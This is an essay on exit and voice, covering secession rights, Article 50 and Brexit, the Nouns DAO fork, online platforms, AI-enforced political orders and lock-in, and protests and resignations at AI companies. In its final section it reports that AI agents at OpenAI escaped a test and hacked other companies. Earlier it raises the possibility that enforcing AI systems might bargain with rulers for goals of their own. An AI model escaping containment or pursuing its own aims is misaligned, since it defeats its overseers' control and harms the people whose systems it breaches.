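In the early 1990s, several Eastern European countries were writing new constitutions. Sunstein (1991), an American legal scholar, argued in *Constitutionalism and Secession* that a constitution should leave out a right to secede, as the American constitution did, rather than include one, as the Soviet constitution did.

Sunstein saw a constitution as a set of commitments people make to govern themselves over the long term. If a region may leave whenever it likes, an ordinary quarrel over taxes or schools can turn into one over whether the country survives. A region with oil or factories that the others badly need could demand special treatment, and its leaders would have a reason to threaten to leave even if they did not want to. Compromise gets harder when everybody is responding to threats instead of arguments. Sunstein accepted that secession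 can be morally justified, but thought a constitution should not guarantee a right to it.

The models of leverage ask when a threat to leave will work. Sunstein was worried about what happens to everyone else when it does.

The economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith had made nearly the opposite case in 1987. In their theory of "internal exit", a ruling coalition taxes everyone else for its own benefit, and holds back only because those people might secede and form their own state. Suppose a region pays 30 a head in taxes and could provide the same public services for itself for 20. It would gain 10 by seceding, so a coalition that wants to keep it can charge no more than 20. In *The Theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)*, Rota-Graziosi (2006) pointed out that they had ignored how secession affects markets and therefore private incomes. If the region would also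 lose 8 a head in trade, the coalition could charge 28.

The same region can fit both Sunstein's description of a blackmailer and Buchanan and Faith's description of a victim. Catalonia is richer than most of Spain, and many Catalans complain that they pay more in taxes than they get back. A threat to leave might protect them from exploitation, or it might let a rich region avoid paying its share. Deciding between these interpretations requires a judgment about what rich regions owe poor ones, which a theory of exit can't provide.

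In *Constitutionalizing the right to secede* (2001), the philosopher Daniel Weinstock defended a right to secede with strict conditions. Politicians threaten secession whether or not the constitution mentions it, as Quebec's did for decades. If the law requires a clear question, a large majority and a waiting period, they must show they have the votes, and an empty threat soon becomes embarrassing. Nevis, a Caribbean island in a federation with Saint Kitts, has a procedure of this kind. About 62 percent of its voters chose independence in 1998, but the constitution required two thirds, so Nevis stayed.

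A government that guarantees exit may write a procedure nobody can complete. The Soviet right to secede had no procedure until April 1990, a few weeks after Lithuania declared independence. The new law required the support of two thirds of a republic's eligible voters and a transition of up to five years.

The entry on secession in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Sunstein for overlooking a middle course, in which a constitution grants no right to secede but lets a region leave by amendment. An amendment normally needs votes from the rest of the country, so the region would have no guaranteed exit and much less to threaten with.

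### When would threats succeed?

Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, modeled a federation with two blocs. The core has enough votes to pass laws and the periphery does not. Membership is worth θ<sub>C</sub> to the core and θ<sub>P</sub> to the periphery, compared with having no federation. The core can pass a law that takes *x* from the periphery and keeps it. The periphery then stays or leaves. Leaving without a legal right costs it *w*, perhaps because it has to fight a war, while leaving under a free exit right costs nothing. The periphery therefore puts up with the law as long as

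$$\theta_P - x \ge -w \ \text{ (no exit right)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta_P - x \ge 0 \ \text{ (free exit right)}$$

and the core takes as much as it can without driving the periphery out. Suppose θ<sub>C</sub> is 5, θ<sub>P</sub> is 3 and *w* is 4.

| Rule | Core takes | Core ends up with | Periphery ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit right and no veto | 7 | 12 | −4 |
| Free exit right | 3 | 8 | 0 |
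| Periphery can veto laws | 0 | 5 | 3 |

A periphery that foresees this will refuse to join without some protection, so an exit right can make a federation possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the Ethiopian constitution includes one partly because its drafters thought they had to offer an inducement to join. But the right only keeps the periphery from being worse off than it would be outside. A veto, which is a form of voice, also lets it keep the benefits of membership.

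Huysmans also used the model to answer Sunstein. The periphery might threaten to leave if the core takes anything, but the core can ignore the threat and take 2, because the periphery would still be 1 better off inside. Empty threats therefore fail if everyone knows what membership is worth to everyone else. Real governments rarely know this. If the core wrongly believed membership was worth only 1 to the periphery, it would take only 1, and the bluff would work. Sunstein's worry therefore still applies wherever a region can hide how much it wants to stay.

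In this model, a free exit right leads to more departures only where the periphery was losing from the start, as a region annexed by force might be, and this affects how to read the historical record. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019), in *From Catalonia to California*, compiled what the world's constitutions said about secession between 1789 and 2015. Very few grant a right to secede today, and most of the countries whose constitutions once did have broken up. Countries with such a right were more likely to break up, but with less violence when they did. An explicit ban was associated with less popular support for secessionist movements. Silence was perhaps the worst choice, because separatists could win support by claiming that the law was on their side, and the government or the courts would then reject the claim, often amid violence.

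These are associations across a small number of unusual countries. The Soviet Union had annexed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia by force, so they would probably have tried to leave regardless of what the constitution promised. Governments may also offer a right to secede because their regions are already restless.

A union whose members can leave may have trouble enforcing its rules. Members obey partly because the others will punish them if they don't, and a member that can leave need not accept the punishment. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) finds that exit options of moderate value make members worse off because more of them break the rules. Members benefit only if the exit option is better than membership. Schoppa's curve also has its low point in the middle, but his explanation is that people stop organizing.

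### Why European governments wanted more say

European countries also avoided rules they disliked by quietly disobeying them while remaining members. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler called this "selective exit" in his 1991 article "The Transformation of Europe". The article used Hirschman's terms to explain how a treaty among governments had turned into something like a federal legal system.

Selective exit is easy under most treaties, because nobody can force a government to comply. The European Court of Justice made it much harder. It ruled in 1963 that people could rely on European law in their own national courts, and in 1964 that European law took priority over conflicting national law. National judges could send questions to the Court and apply the answers themselves. A government that wanted to ignore a European rule now had to defy its own courts.

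Weiler argued that governments demanded more control over making the law once they could no longer disobey it. In 1965 France began boycotting meetings of the Council, where ministers from the member countries made the laws. The boycott ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise, which in practice let any country block a decision that affected its very important interests. Weiler thought governments could accept binding law because each could block new laws it found intolerable.

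The timing fits Weiler's argument, but France's motives fit it less well. President de Gaulle was quarreling over farm money, the European Commission's ambitions and a planned move to majority voting, and the court's rulings had little to do with the dispute. Weiler's argument better explains why governments tolerated the court than why France wanted a veto.

East Germans had gained no such voice when their exit was closed. European governments were in a much stronger position because they had written the treaties and could still refuse to cooperate. People who lose an exit may want more voice, but they get it only if they have some other power.

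From 1987, the member countries used majority voting for many laws on the single market. A government could now lose a vote and still have to obey the result. Weiler warned that this upset the balance between exit and voice.

### Article 50

Huysmans thinks this loss of the veto explains why the European Union adopted a formal right to leave. The idea came out of a convention in 2002 and 2003, when ten countries were preparing to join. They were the first newcomers to differ greatly from the existing members and also join after majority voting had replaced unanimity. As the model predicts, they had reason to fear laws that would suit the majority but hurt them. Huysmans coded the positions of 94 convention delegates and found that how much a delegate's country differed from the rest helped explain whether the delegate supported an exit right.

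The right to leave took effect in 2009 as Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union. A country decides to leave under its own constitution and notifies the other members, who cannot refuse. The two sides then negotiate a withdrawal agreement. Membership ends when the agreement takes effect or, without one, two years after the notice, unless the country and all the other members agree to extend that period.

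The two-year limit stops the other members from trapping a departing country in endless talks. It also puts pressure on that country, which usually has more to lose than they do if time runs out. Weinstock hoped that burdens of this kind would discourage bluffing, but the EU's court reduced this one in 2018 by ruling that a country can take back its notice before it leaves.

Britain sought concessions by threatening to leave the EU before it used its right to leave. In February 2016, ahead of a referendum, Prime Minister David Cameron obtained a promise to limit some welfare benefits for workers from other EU countries and to exempt Britain from the goal of "ever closer union". He did not get control over how many of those workers could come. The other governments wanted Britain to stay, but they valued free movement more. In June, 52 percent of voters chose to leave, and the promised concessions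 lapsed. Britain gave notice in March 2017, extended the deadline three times and left on January 31, 2020.

Article 50 belongs to countries, so individuals who had voted to remain had to go along. In Scotland they were 62 percent of voters.

### What changed after Britain left

Support for leaving the EU fell in other member countries after Britain voted to leave, though many people had expected some of them to follow. In the European Social Survey, the share of people who said they would vote to leave dropped between 2016–17 and 2020–22 in the member countries with comparable data. In Finland it fell from about 29 percent to about 15 percent. Marine Le Pen's party in France and the Sweden Democrats stopped campaigning to leave and said they would change the EU from within.

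The years of trouble over Brexit probably put people off leaving the EU, although the pandemic may also have changed how they saw it. If Brexit was the cause, one country's exit moved critics in other countries from exit toward voice, which neither the drain effect nor the leverage effect would predict. It also made their threats to leave less believable.

The EU then carried out a reform that Britain would probably have resisted. In July 2020, the 27 remaining governments agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together to help their economies recover from the pandemic, including €390 billion for grants. They had never borrowed jointly on anything like that scale. Every member country had to approve the legal decision that authorized the borrowing, so any one of them could have blocked it.

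Nobody can be sure what Britain would have done. In December 2011, Cameron blocked an EU treaty change to tighten budget rules, and most of the other countries signed a separate treaty instead. They might have worked around Britain again in 2020. The pandemic also mattered more than Britain's absence, because it persuaded Germany to drop its long opposition to joint debt. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden still resisted, and they got the grants cut from a proposed €500 billion.

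Still, the case shows that Hirschman's account of the drain is incomplete, because exit can also remove people who block change. Suppose a reform needs 60 percent of the vote in a group of 100 and has 57 supporters. If 6 opponents leave, the supporters are 57 out of 94, or nearly 61 percent, and the reform passes. Under a unanimity rule, a reform can pass because one determined opponent leaves.

Britain was a reformer on some subjects and an obstacle on others. British governments had done a great deal to create the single market, and when Britain left, governments that shared its preference for free trade and small budgets lost their largest ally. The remaining members found it easier to integrate further but harder to do some of what Britain had wanted.

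### Leaving with a share of the money

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money and voting rules in programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single person controls. Members hold tokens that carry votes. When a proposal to spend money passes, the software makes the payment automatically.

Moloch DAO, which started in 2019 to fund work on the Ethereum blockchain, made leaving part of the program. Under its "ragequit" rule, members can destroy their shares and collect the corresponding part of the treasury. A member with *s* of the *S* shares in a treasury of *T* receives

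$$T \times \frac{s}{S}$$

After a proposal passes, members can leave during a waiting period before the software pays out. Those who voted for the proposal must stay until it has been carried out.

Suppose an organization has 100 shares and a treasury of 100 ether, the currency of Ethereum. A majority with 60 shares votes to pay itself the whole treasury. The other members quit during the waiting period and take their 40 ether, so the majority gets only the 60 it already owned. This is the limit on exploitation that Buchanan and Faith had in mind, and no court has to enforce it.

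The same rule makes it harder to pay for things that benefit everyone. If the group has 100 shares and votes to spend 10 ether on free software, the cost is 0.10 ether per share. If members with 40 shares leave before the money is spent, the cost rises to about 0.17 ether per remaining share, and those who left can still use the software. Moloch's designers limited this risk with a rule that cancels a proposal if members' exits leave less than a third of the shares.

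### The Nouns split

Nouns DAO started in 2021. Every day it auctioned one Noun, a unique digital token depicting a cartoon character, which gave the buyer a vote on how to spend the auction money. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Nouns DAO fractures in 27 million split*, the group paid for short films, eyeglasses for children and a partnership with Bud Light for a Super Bowl commercial.

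Some members thought this was wasteful but could not win the votes to stop it. In May 2023, developers announced a new exit right for Nouns, which they presented as protection for a minority against "a tyrannical majority". They rejected plain ragequit for the main group and chose a "fork", in which dissatisfied members leave together and set up a copy of the organization with their share of the money. They wanted exits to be rare and to involve many people, which would make the right harder to abuse for financial gain.

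Members who wanted to fork put their Nouns in escrow, where the tokens could not be used to vote. They could name the proposals that had driven them out and add an explanation. Once 20 percent of all Nouns were in escrow, anyone could trigger the fork. Other members then had about a week to join, during which the original group could not carry out any proposals.

Each member of the new organization would be able to ragequit individually. The developers gave the example of a fork with 140 Nouns, in which the owners of 130 gang up on the owners of the other 10. Without ragequit, the minority would have no way out, because 10 Nouns is far short of the 20 percent needed to fork again. The developers also knew that a hostile majority could follow its victims into the fork, and left individual ragequit as the last defense.

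ChainCatcher's *All DAO organizations are either forking or on the path to forking* dates the adoption of the fork to August 2023, when members passed Proposal 356. CoinDesk (2023) reported that the treasury then held 30,620 ether, worth about $50 million, or roughly 36.5 ether per Noun. By September 9, the owners of 214 Nouns had joined the fork, more than enough for it to take effect. When it took effect on September 15, more than half of all Nouns had left with over $27 million, according to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days*. The fork received 16,750 ether, about 55 percent of the treasury.

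### Why did so many leave?

The fork reportedly began with members who objected to the spending, and some members who left also complained about poor decisions and weak leadership. Others wanted a quick profit. Nouns had been trading for less than their share of the treasury, so a trader could, for example, buy one for 30 ether and redeem it for 36. CoinDesk named one trader, DCFGod, who owned 28 Nouns.

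A guaranteed payout can therefore attract people who join in order to leave. Those who did so at Nouns had no interest in reforming it, and no change in its spending would have been worth as much to them as the cash. But the low price that attracted them was also a kind of complaint by the sellers. Investors would probably not have sold a claim on 36 ether for 30 if they had trusted the group to use the money well and could have withdrawn it at any time.

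The 20 percent threshold may have made the exodus larger. On most days, owners who wanted to leave could not take their share of the treasury with them. The fork let them do so for about a week, and those who missed it would have to wait until another 20 percent of the tokens moved. Kelly Werder, a longtime participant, told Blockworks that she had expected 30 to 40 percent of the treasury to leave.

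The share of holders who left was smaller than the share of tokens that left with them. The Defiant's *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To 'Rage Quit' Through New Fork* quoted a member who stayed as saying that two thirds of the original holders remained. It also reported that five people had redeemed 152 Nouns, over half of the defections it counted. An organization that allocates votes by token can lose most of its votes when a few members with many tokens leave.

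### What happened to governance afterwards

The members who left mostly did not build the better-run Nouns that some of them had promised. Their new organization's treasury fell from 16,750 to 7,700 ether in three days as members used ragequit to withdraw their shares. It held less than 1,000 ether by the time the original group forked again, according to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again*. The second fork took another 62 Nouns and about 2,035 ether out of the original group.

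In the original group, many members were pleased to see the critics go. The newsletter The Metaversalist reported that they expected proposals to be easier to manage without people who doubted the project or its leaders. The group also had at least 464 returned Nouns, which a prominent member wanted to give to people who would help the project.

A critic of the spending would call this a drain effect, since the members most likely to demand restraint had left. Supporters of the spending would say that the obstacles to progress had gone. Both descriptions fit, as they do for Britain. Quicker votes would show only that the remaining members agreed more, not that they made better decisions. The second fork suggests that some discontent remained after the first, or at least a chance to profit.

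The exit right protected the minority's money, but it did much less to help critics change how Nouns spent the rest. This was partly because so many of the people threatening to leave only wanted to leave.

### Online communities with easy exit and little voice

Nouns holders at least had votes that the software carried out, which most people online do not have. In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) define "affective voice" as speech that tries to persuade or move people, such as a complaint that thousands of people share. They contrast it with "effective voice", which has a binding result under transparent rules, such as a vote that removes a moderator. Social media platforms give people many ways to use affective voice but very few ways to use effective voice.

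A member can leave an online group with one click, and starting a rival group is often free. People still complain online constantly, though Hirschman might have expected such easy exit to make them speak up less. They usually have no way to make the administrators act. Administrators can silence or remove members, who can rarely vote them out.

Easy exit from groups may be partly to blame, but Frey and Schneider's account points at least as much to the difficulty of leaving the platforms. Someone who quits a Facebook group is still on Facebook, where her friends are, and the company may learn something from her departure that helps it sell advertising. A few big platforms dominate because people want to be where everyone else is, so the companies have little to fear from users leaving either a group or the platform.

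Affective voice can still work. Reddit's moderators once acted together and forced out the company's chief executive. They had some power because Reddit relied on their unpaid work, so they resemble the people rulers need to keep.

Offering binding votes doesn't guarantee that people will use them. Facebook held a vote on its policies in 2009 and promised to honor the result if 30 percent of active users, or about 60 million people, took part. Only about 600,000 did. Frey and Schneider suggest several possible reasons, including laziness, dull subject matter and a dislike of both options. The threshold was also very high for users who had never governed anything together.

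Anyone unhappy with an open-source software project can copy its code and start a competing version. Yet when the creator of the Python programming language gave up his role as "benevolent dictator", the developers spent months discussing how to replace him and then voted for an elected board. Easy exit doesn't have to crowd out voice, at least among people who have worked together for years and care about what they have made. But copying the code is much easier than persuading other developers to come along, so few of them may have had a realistic alternative to staying.

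### How much do these groups resemble a state?

Nouns members had joined to manage a shared treasury. They bought their votes, so the rich had more, and a few people held many of the roughly 840 votes. Members could leave without moving house and take their share of the treasury in a form they could spend anywhere. Few emigrants can do the same, because much of what they have put into a country is in roads, schools and other people.

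Members who left Nouns also kept the protection of the law. They still lived in a country with courts, police and hospitals, as did Britons after leaving the European Union. Even the EU is a weak model of a state in this respect, since its members have their own governments and armies to fall back on. No program can guarantee that another state will admit someone who leaves her own.

The guarantee itself may transfer better to states. East Germans had to persuade an official before they could emigrate, but a Noun owner in the fork could collect her money without doing so. Members could vote to change the program, but a minority that expected such a vote could leave first if it held 20 percent of the tokens. A state could similarly use software to release a person's savings or records when she decides to leave. Its government would still control the border, and the software would protect her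 only if officials could not override it.

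## Would AI enforcement make the loss of dissenters harder to repair?

No study appears to have tested this question directly. The most useful arguments are about how AI might affect governments in general, with little about emigration, so any conclusions about the people who leave or those who stay behind are inferences.

Ordinary organizations can recover from losing their critics. Swedish unions, for example, kept recruiting for decades while workers emigrated to America. Recovery requires new critics and rulers who have some reason to listen to them. AI enforcement could make both less likely, though AI might also make it easier for remaining members to speak up.

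### Governments that live off AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their people fairly well mostly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Governments have historically extended schooling and political rights partly to get this help. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. A government that lived off those profits, they write, "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation." They compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives off income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing anyone much.

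This would weaken the leverage effect, because rulers would lose less when members left. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 from residents and 20 from AI companies. If a tenth of the residents leave, it loses 8. If residents pay only 10 and AI companies pay 90, the same departures cost it 1. If it also spends 60 a year on a basic income for residents, the departures save it 6, leaving it 5 better off. Residents have the same right to leave in all three cases, but in the last one the government has a financial reason to welcome their departure.

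Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, a 2026 defense of markets and democracy for the far future, think the comparison with rentier states is mistaken. Hazem Beblawi, the economist whose account of rentier states Kulveit and colleagues rely on, used the term for countries that get most of their money from abroad and need only a few people to collect it, such as a Gulf monarchy that owns its oil and sells it to foreigners. An AI economy would produce its wealth at home, and if citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on their taxes. They could refuse to pay or threaten to halt production, much as workers can strike today.

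Goldstein and Salib add that ownership might not matter much where elections work. They borrow from selectorate theory, which holds that leaders do what keeps their essential supporters happy. In a democracy, those supporters are about half the voters, too many to buy off with private favors, so leaders provide things that benefit nearly everyone. If one company owned all the AI, its owners would have few votes, and the majority could tax the company heavily or take it over. Norway's government has remained responsive to its citizens despite the country's enormous oil wealth. It still has to win elections and needs private companies to extract the oil.

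They also doubt that human work would become worthless. Even if AI were better at every task, there might not be enough of it to do everything, and people could earn good wages doing the rest. They accept that wages could fall if people and AI systems competed for the same scarce resources, such as energy or land.

The reply is most convincing for countries that are already democratic when powerful AI arrives, which is the case Goldstein and Salib have in mind. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but to matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, and voters might find the results too complicated to criticize. The two sides disagree about whether votes alone can control a government that needs little else from its people.

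Neither of Goldstein and Salib's arguments does much to strengthen the threat to leave. An AI owner who emigrates puts pressure on the government only if she takes the taxable business with her. Suppose the departing tenth of residents own a tenth of the AI companies and move that business abroad. The government then loses 10 in taxes and saves 6 on basic income, so it is 4 worse off and has some reason to keep them. But if they only hold shares in companies whose data centers stay in the country, the government can keep taxing those companies after the shareholders leave.

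Voters who leave may make a leader safer. Suppose a leader has the support of 51 voters out of 100, and 20 of her opponents emigrate and lose their votes. She now needs only 41 votes out of 80, so she could lose 10 of her own supporters and still have a majority. If Goldstein and Salib are right, people in an AI-backed democracy could keep their voice through voting and owning property, but guaranteed exit would add little to it.

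### Enforcement without people

Governments also depend on the people who enforce their rules. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Rulers therefore have a reason to limit how badly they treat the part of the population their forces come from. Officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. AI systems that did these jobs as instructed would remove both restraints.

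AI enforcement could matter a great deal after an order has lost its most outspoken members. Some of the remaining doubters are likely to work for the order and to have doubts because they see what its rules do to people. An inspector who thinks a rule is senseless can overlook a violation or tell her superiors that the rule isn't working. If software replaces her, the order loses an internal critic even if she remains a member.

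Surveillance might make it harder for new critics to organize. Kulveit and colleagues think that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the authorities. In East Germany, the exit-visa process exposed discontented people only when they applied to leave, whereas an AI system could look for likely dissenters among people who had not applied.

AI enforcement would make many mistakes, because few people organize protests. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of a million would organize one if they had the chance. A system that identifies 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 9,000 organizers and 49,500 other people. A government that imprisoned everyone flagged would punish more than five other people for each organizer, and might create new opponents.

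But a government could use the same list more gently if exit were guaranteed. It could deny promotions to everyone on the list, or offer them a generous payment to emigrate. Mistakes in the list would then do the government much less harm, since people who had never meant to protest could turn down the money and stay. The government could still encourage its critics to leave, even though guaranteed exit would prevent it from trapping them.

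Automated enforcement would also make it harder to disobey quietly. According to Weiler, European governments responded to strict enforcement by demanding more say, but they had vetoes. Ordinary members of an AI-backed order might have no veto and might find it easier to obey or leave than to demand more say.

Rulers learn from disobedience, too. If half the shopkeepers in a town ignore a licensing rule, an official may wonder whether the rule makes sense. If software makes them all comply, the official will see a rule that everybody follows. Rulers could use the same monitoring systems to find out whether the rule does harm, but they are more likely to want to know if they are making honest mistakes than if they are protecting themselves.

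Goldstein and Salib are less sure that AI would make rulers secure. The technology that helps a government detect a revolt might also give ordinary people cheap, powerful weapons. The AI systems that enforce the rules might also bargain with the rulers to advance goals of their own. A political order that changed its rules because its rulers feared armed citizens or their own AI systems would still not be correctable.

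But fear of revolt can lead to peaceful reform. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich would rather pay higher taxes than face a revolution. The poor don't trust a promise of higher taxes, because the rich could break it once the danger had passed. The rich therefore give the poor the vote, which is much harder to take back. If AI made revolt hopeless, the rich in this model would have no reason to share power.

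### Would dissent return?

In an ordinary state, children grow up under rules they never chose and form their own opinions. New dissenters can therefore replace those who left, even if nobody plans it.

Suppose 20 of a country's 100 adults are critics and 10 of them leave. Critics are then 10 out of 90, or about 11 percent. Suppose also that each generation would be 20 percent critics if its members ignored their elders, and that *r* is how strongly they take after them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The share of critics in the next generation, in percent, is

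$$d_{\text{next}} = 20 + r\,(d_{\text{now}} - 20)$$

If *r* is 0.5 and the critics in each generation stay, their share rises to about 15.6 percent, then 17.8, then 18.9, so three generations repair most of the loss. If half of the critics leave in each generation, their share of those who remain settles at about 7 percent. A permanent right to leave could therefore keep dissent low even without AI.

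With AI, new critics might appear but be unable to change anything. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, it would be technically possible to build an institution that pursued the same values for millions of years.

Past governments could not do this because their leaders died and their successors had other ideas, soldiers changed sides, and foreigners invaded. Even with written laws, later readers have to guess what the lawmakers would have wanted in a situation they never imagined. An institution run by AI could store a detailed record of its founders' views, or AI systems that had learned those views thoroughly, and consult them whenever a new question came up.

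Keeping several copies of the record would protect it. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Finnveden and colleagues suggest similar protection for judgments. The institution could restart an AI system from its original state to check whether newer systems had drifted, or ask many slightly different systems and follow the majority.

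In an order with guaranteed exit, the timing of the record would then matter a great deal. Suppose most of the critics leave in the first ten years, and in the eleventh the remaining members store their values in the AI systems that enforce the rules. The record would leave out the critics' objections. Their views might become common again two generations later, but the systems would still apply the values of the people who had stayed. In an ordinary state the imbalance would have faded, but here it could last as long as the systems did.

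Long lives could have a similar effect without any stored record. If medicine ended aging, which Finnveden and colleagues think is possible, the same people might stay in charge indefinitely and few newcomers would replace them. But ending aging may prolong rule less than this implies. Finnveden and colleagues mention a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Dictators evidently lose power for many other reasons, but AI enforcement might remove some of those too.

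Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely. They are more confident that computers could store the intended values accurately than that AI systems would keep to them, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI system values reliably. They also think that some stability could be good. For instance, an institution might resist all changes except those made by democratic vote. AI could then protect elections, or the right to leave, from rulers who wanted to abolish them.

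Goldstein and Salib's more basic objection is that the argument relies on a "dominant institution" with no serious military or economic rival, and none has ever existed. They see no obvious way for one to emerge from countries with regular elections and power divided among several branches of government. Groups with different values might use AI to enforce a bargain, but they already have contracts and laws for that, and it isn't clear why they would want a bargain that nobody could ever revise.

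Guaranteed exit gives another reason for doubt. People can leave an order only if there is somewhere else to go, and a world with other independent orders doesn't have one dominant institution. Outsiders can also bring about change. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Members of an AI-backed order could make a similar comparison if they could see better places and move to them.

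Losing dissenters could do lasting harm long before anything like permanent lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rulers could first make their institutions stable for a few decades, then extend that period as the technology improved. Even a few decades is a long time to live under a bad rule. Goldstein and Salib would probably also see this as a danger, since they think elections become more valuable when bad policies could last longer. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the people responsible.

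### Could AI make protest cheaper?

Software can reduce some of the effort that voice takes. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) that people who depend on the big AI companies have no exit and no voice. She offers Taiwan as evidence that technology can be used more democratically.

In 2024, fake videos promoting investment scams were flooding Taiwan. The digital ministry invited people by text message and used a lottery to choose 447 who resembled the population. They met online to discuss what internet platforms should do. Many initially wanted the government to force platforms to disclose how their algorithms worked, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within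 months, the government passed a law that made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required them to disclose deepfakes.

A petition would probably have shown only the participants' first opinion, so the discussion gave the government better information. Its influence on the law is harder to judge, because the government might have acted against such a visible problem anyway. Stanger also reports that trust in Taiwan's government rose from about 9 percent in 2014 to over 70 percent by 2020. The figures come from Audrey Tang, the former digital minister who promoted this approach, and the rise came before the discussion about scams.

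Her American example is Warren County, Kentucky, which has nearly 150,000 people and expects its population to double. The county used the same open-source software as Taiwan to ask residents what the area should become over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 of them, about one in twenty, responded, proposing 4,000 ideas and voting on them. That is high participation for a month-long local planning project, but the respondents chose to take part and may have been unusually interested in politics.

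A lottery like Taiwan's is a good remedy for substitution because it can reach people who would not have bothered to complain, but it can't reach people who have already left. In the earlier example of an organization with 20 vocal members out of 100, a representative sample of 447 people from a population with the same mix would include about 89 vocal ones. If 15 of every 20 vocal members left before the draw, the sample would include only about 26. It would fairly represent everyone who remained but still miss most of the original criticism.

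AI could perhaps represent the people who left. A departing member could record her objections and let an AI system raise them whenever a related question came up, much as Finnveden and colleagues imagine storing the views of an institution's founders. New members would at least hear why earlier ones left. Nobody seems to have tried this at the scale of a political order.

Such an advocate could inform people but couldn't strike, pay taxes or threaten to leave, so rulers would have no practical reason to listen to it. Giving it a vote would be worse. Goldstein and Salib warn that people can produce AI systems cheaply and shape their preferences, so if each system had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election. They would rather let an AI system propose ideas and defend them in public, but they doubt it would persuade many people of anything very unfamiliar.

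Control over the tools matters as much as their quality. Stanger cites Facebook's Oversight Board, a kind of court for decisions about what people may post, which eventually received more than $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the company's rules on speech without consulting the board. An order that ran its own system for collecting complaints could ignore that system in the same way. Stanger would prefer local institutions such as libraries to run small AI systems under charters that expire unless the community renews them. This would give later residents a regular chance to reject what earlier ones set up.

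### Protest and resignation at AI companies

Exit and voice are easy to observe among the staff of AI companies, because many of them worry about what their employers are building and the best researchers can find another job quickly. They are not subjects of an AI-backed order, but their employers could one day supply the systems that such an order would use.

In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that restricted criticism of the company. It has since changed them. That year, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A political order could similarly let anyone leave on condition that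 they keep quiet afterwards. This would honor the right to exit, but the people at home would still miss what emigrants could have told them.

By 2026, many employees of AI companies were speaking out while still working at them. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). On July 28, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of several leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

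*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes a copy of the signatures saved that day. It lists 1,134 people, nearly a quarter of whom (267) signed anonymously even though hundreds of others had signed openly. The total later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, though it was fairly easy to endorse because it didn't ask them to stop anything immediately.

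Both companies paused some training that summer, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributes this partly to concern among staff. But a week before the statement appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees and their managers were reacting to the same events, so it is hard to tell how much the employees' protest contributed to the pauses.

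The best evidence of employees' leverage comes from *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Top researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had publicly criticized. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from opposing regulation to supporting bills in Illinois and California.

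OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Other people close to the companies said that executives were responding to safety incidents and a political backlash. These explanations could all be partly true. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, agrees that companies listen because they fear losing staff and failing to hire new ones, but he is an advocate urging employees to object, and he offers his own judgment without measuring the effect.

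One resignation seems to have encouraged others to speak. In early September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead research teams at Anthropic, publicly supported some of his claims while keeping their jobs. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

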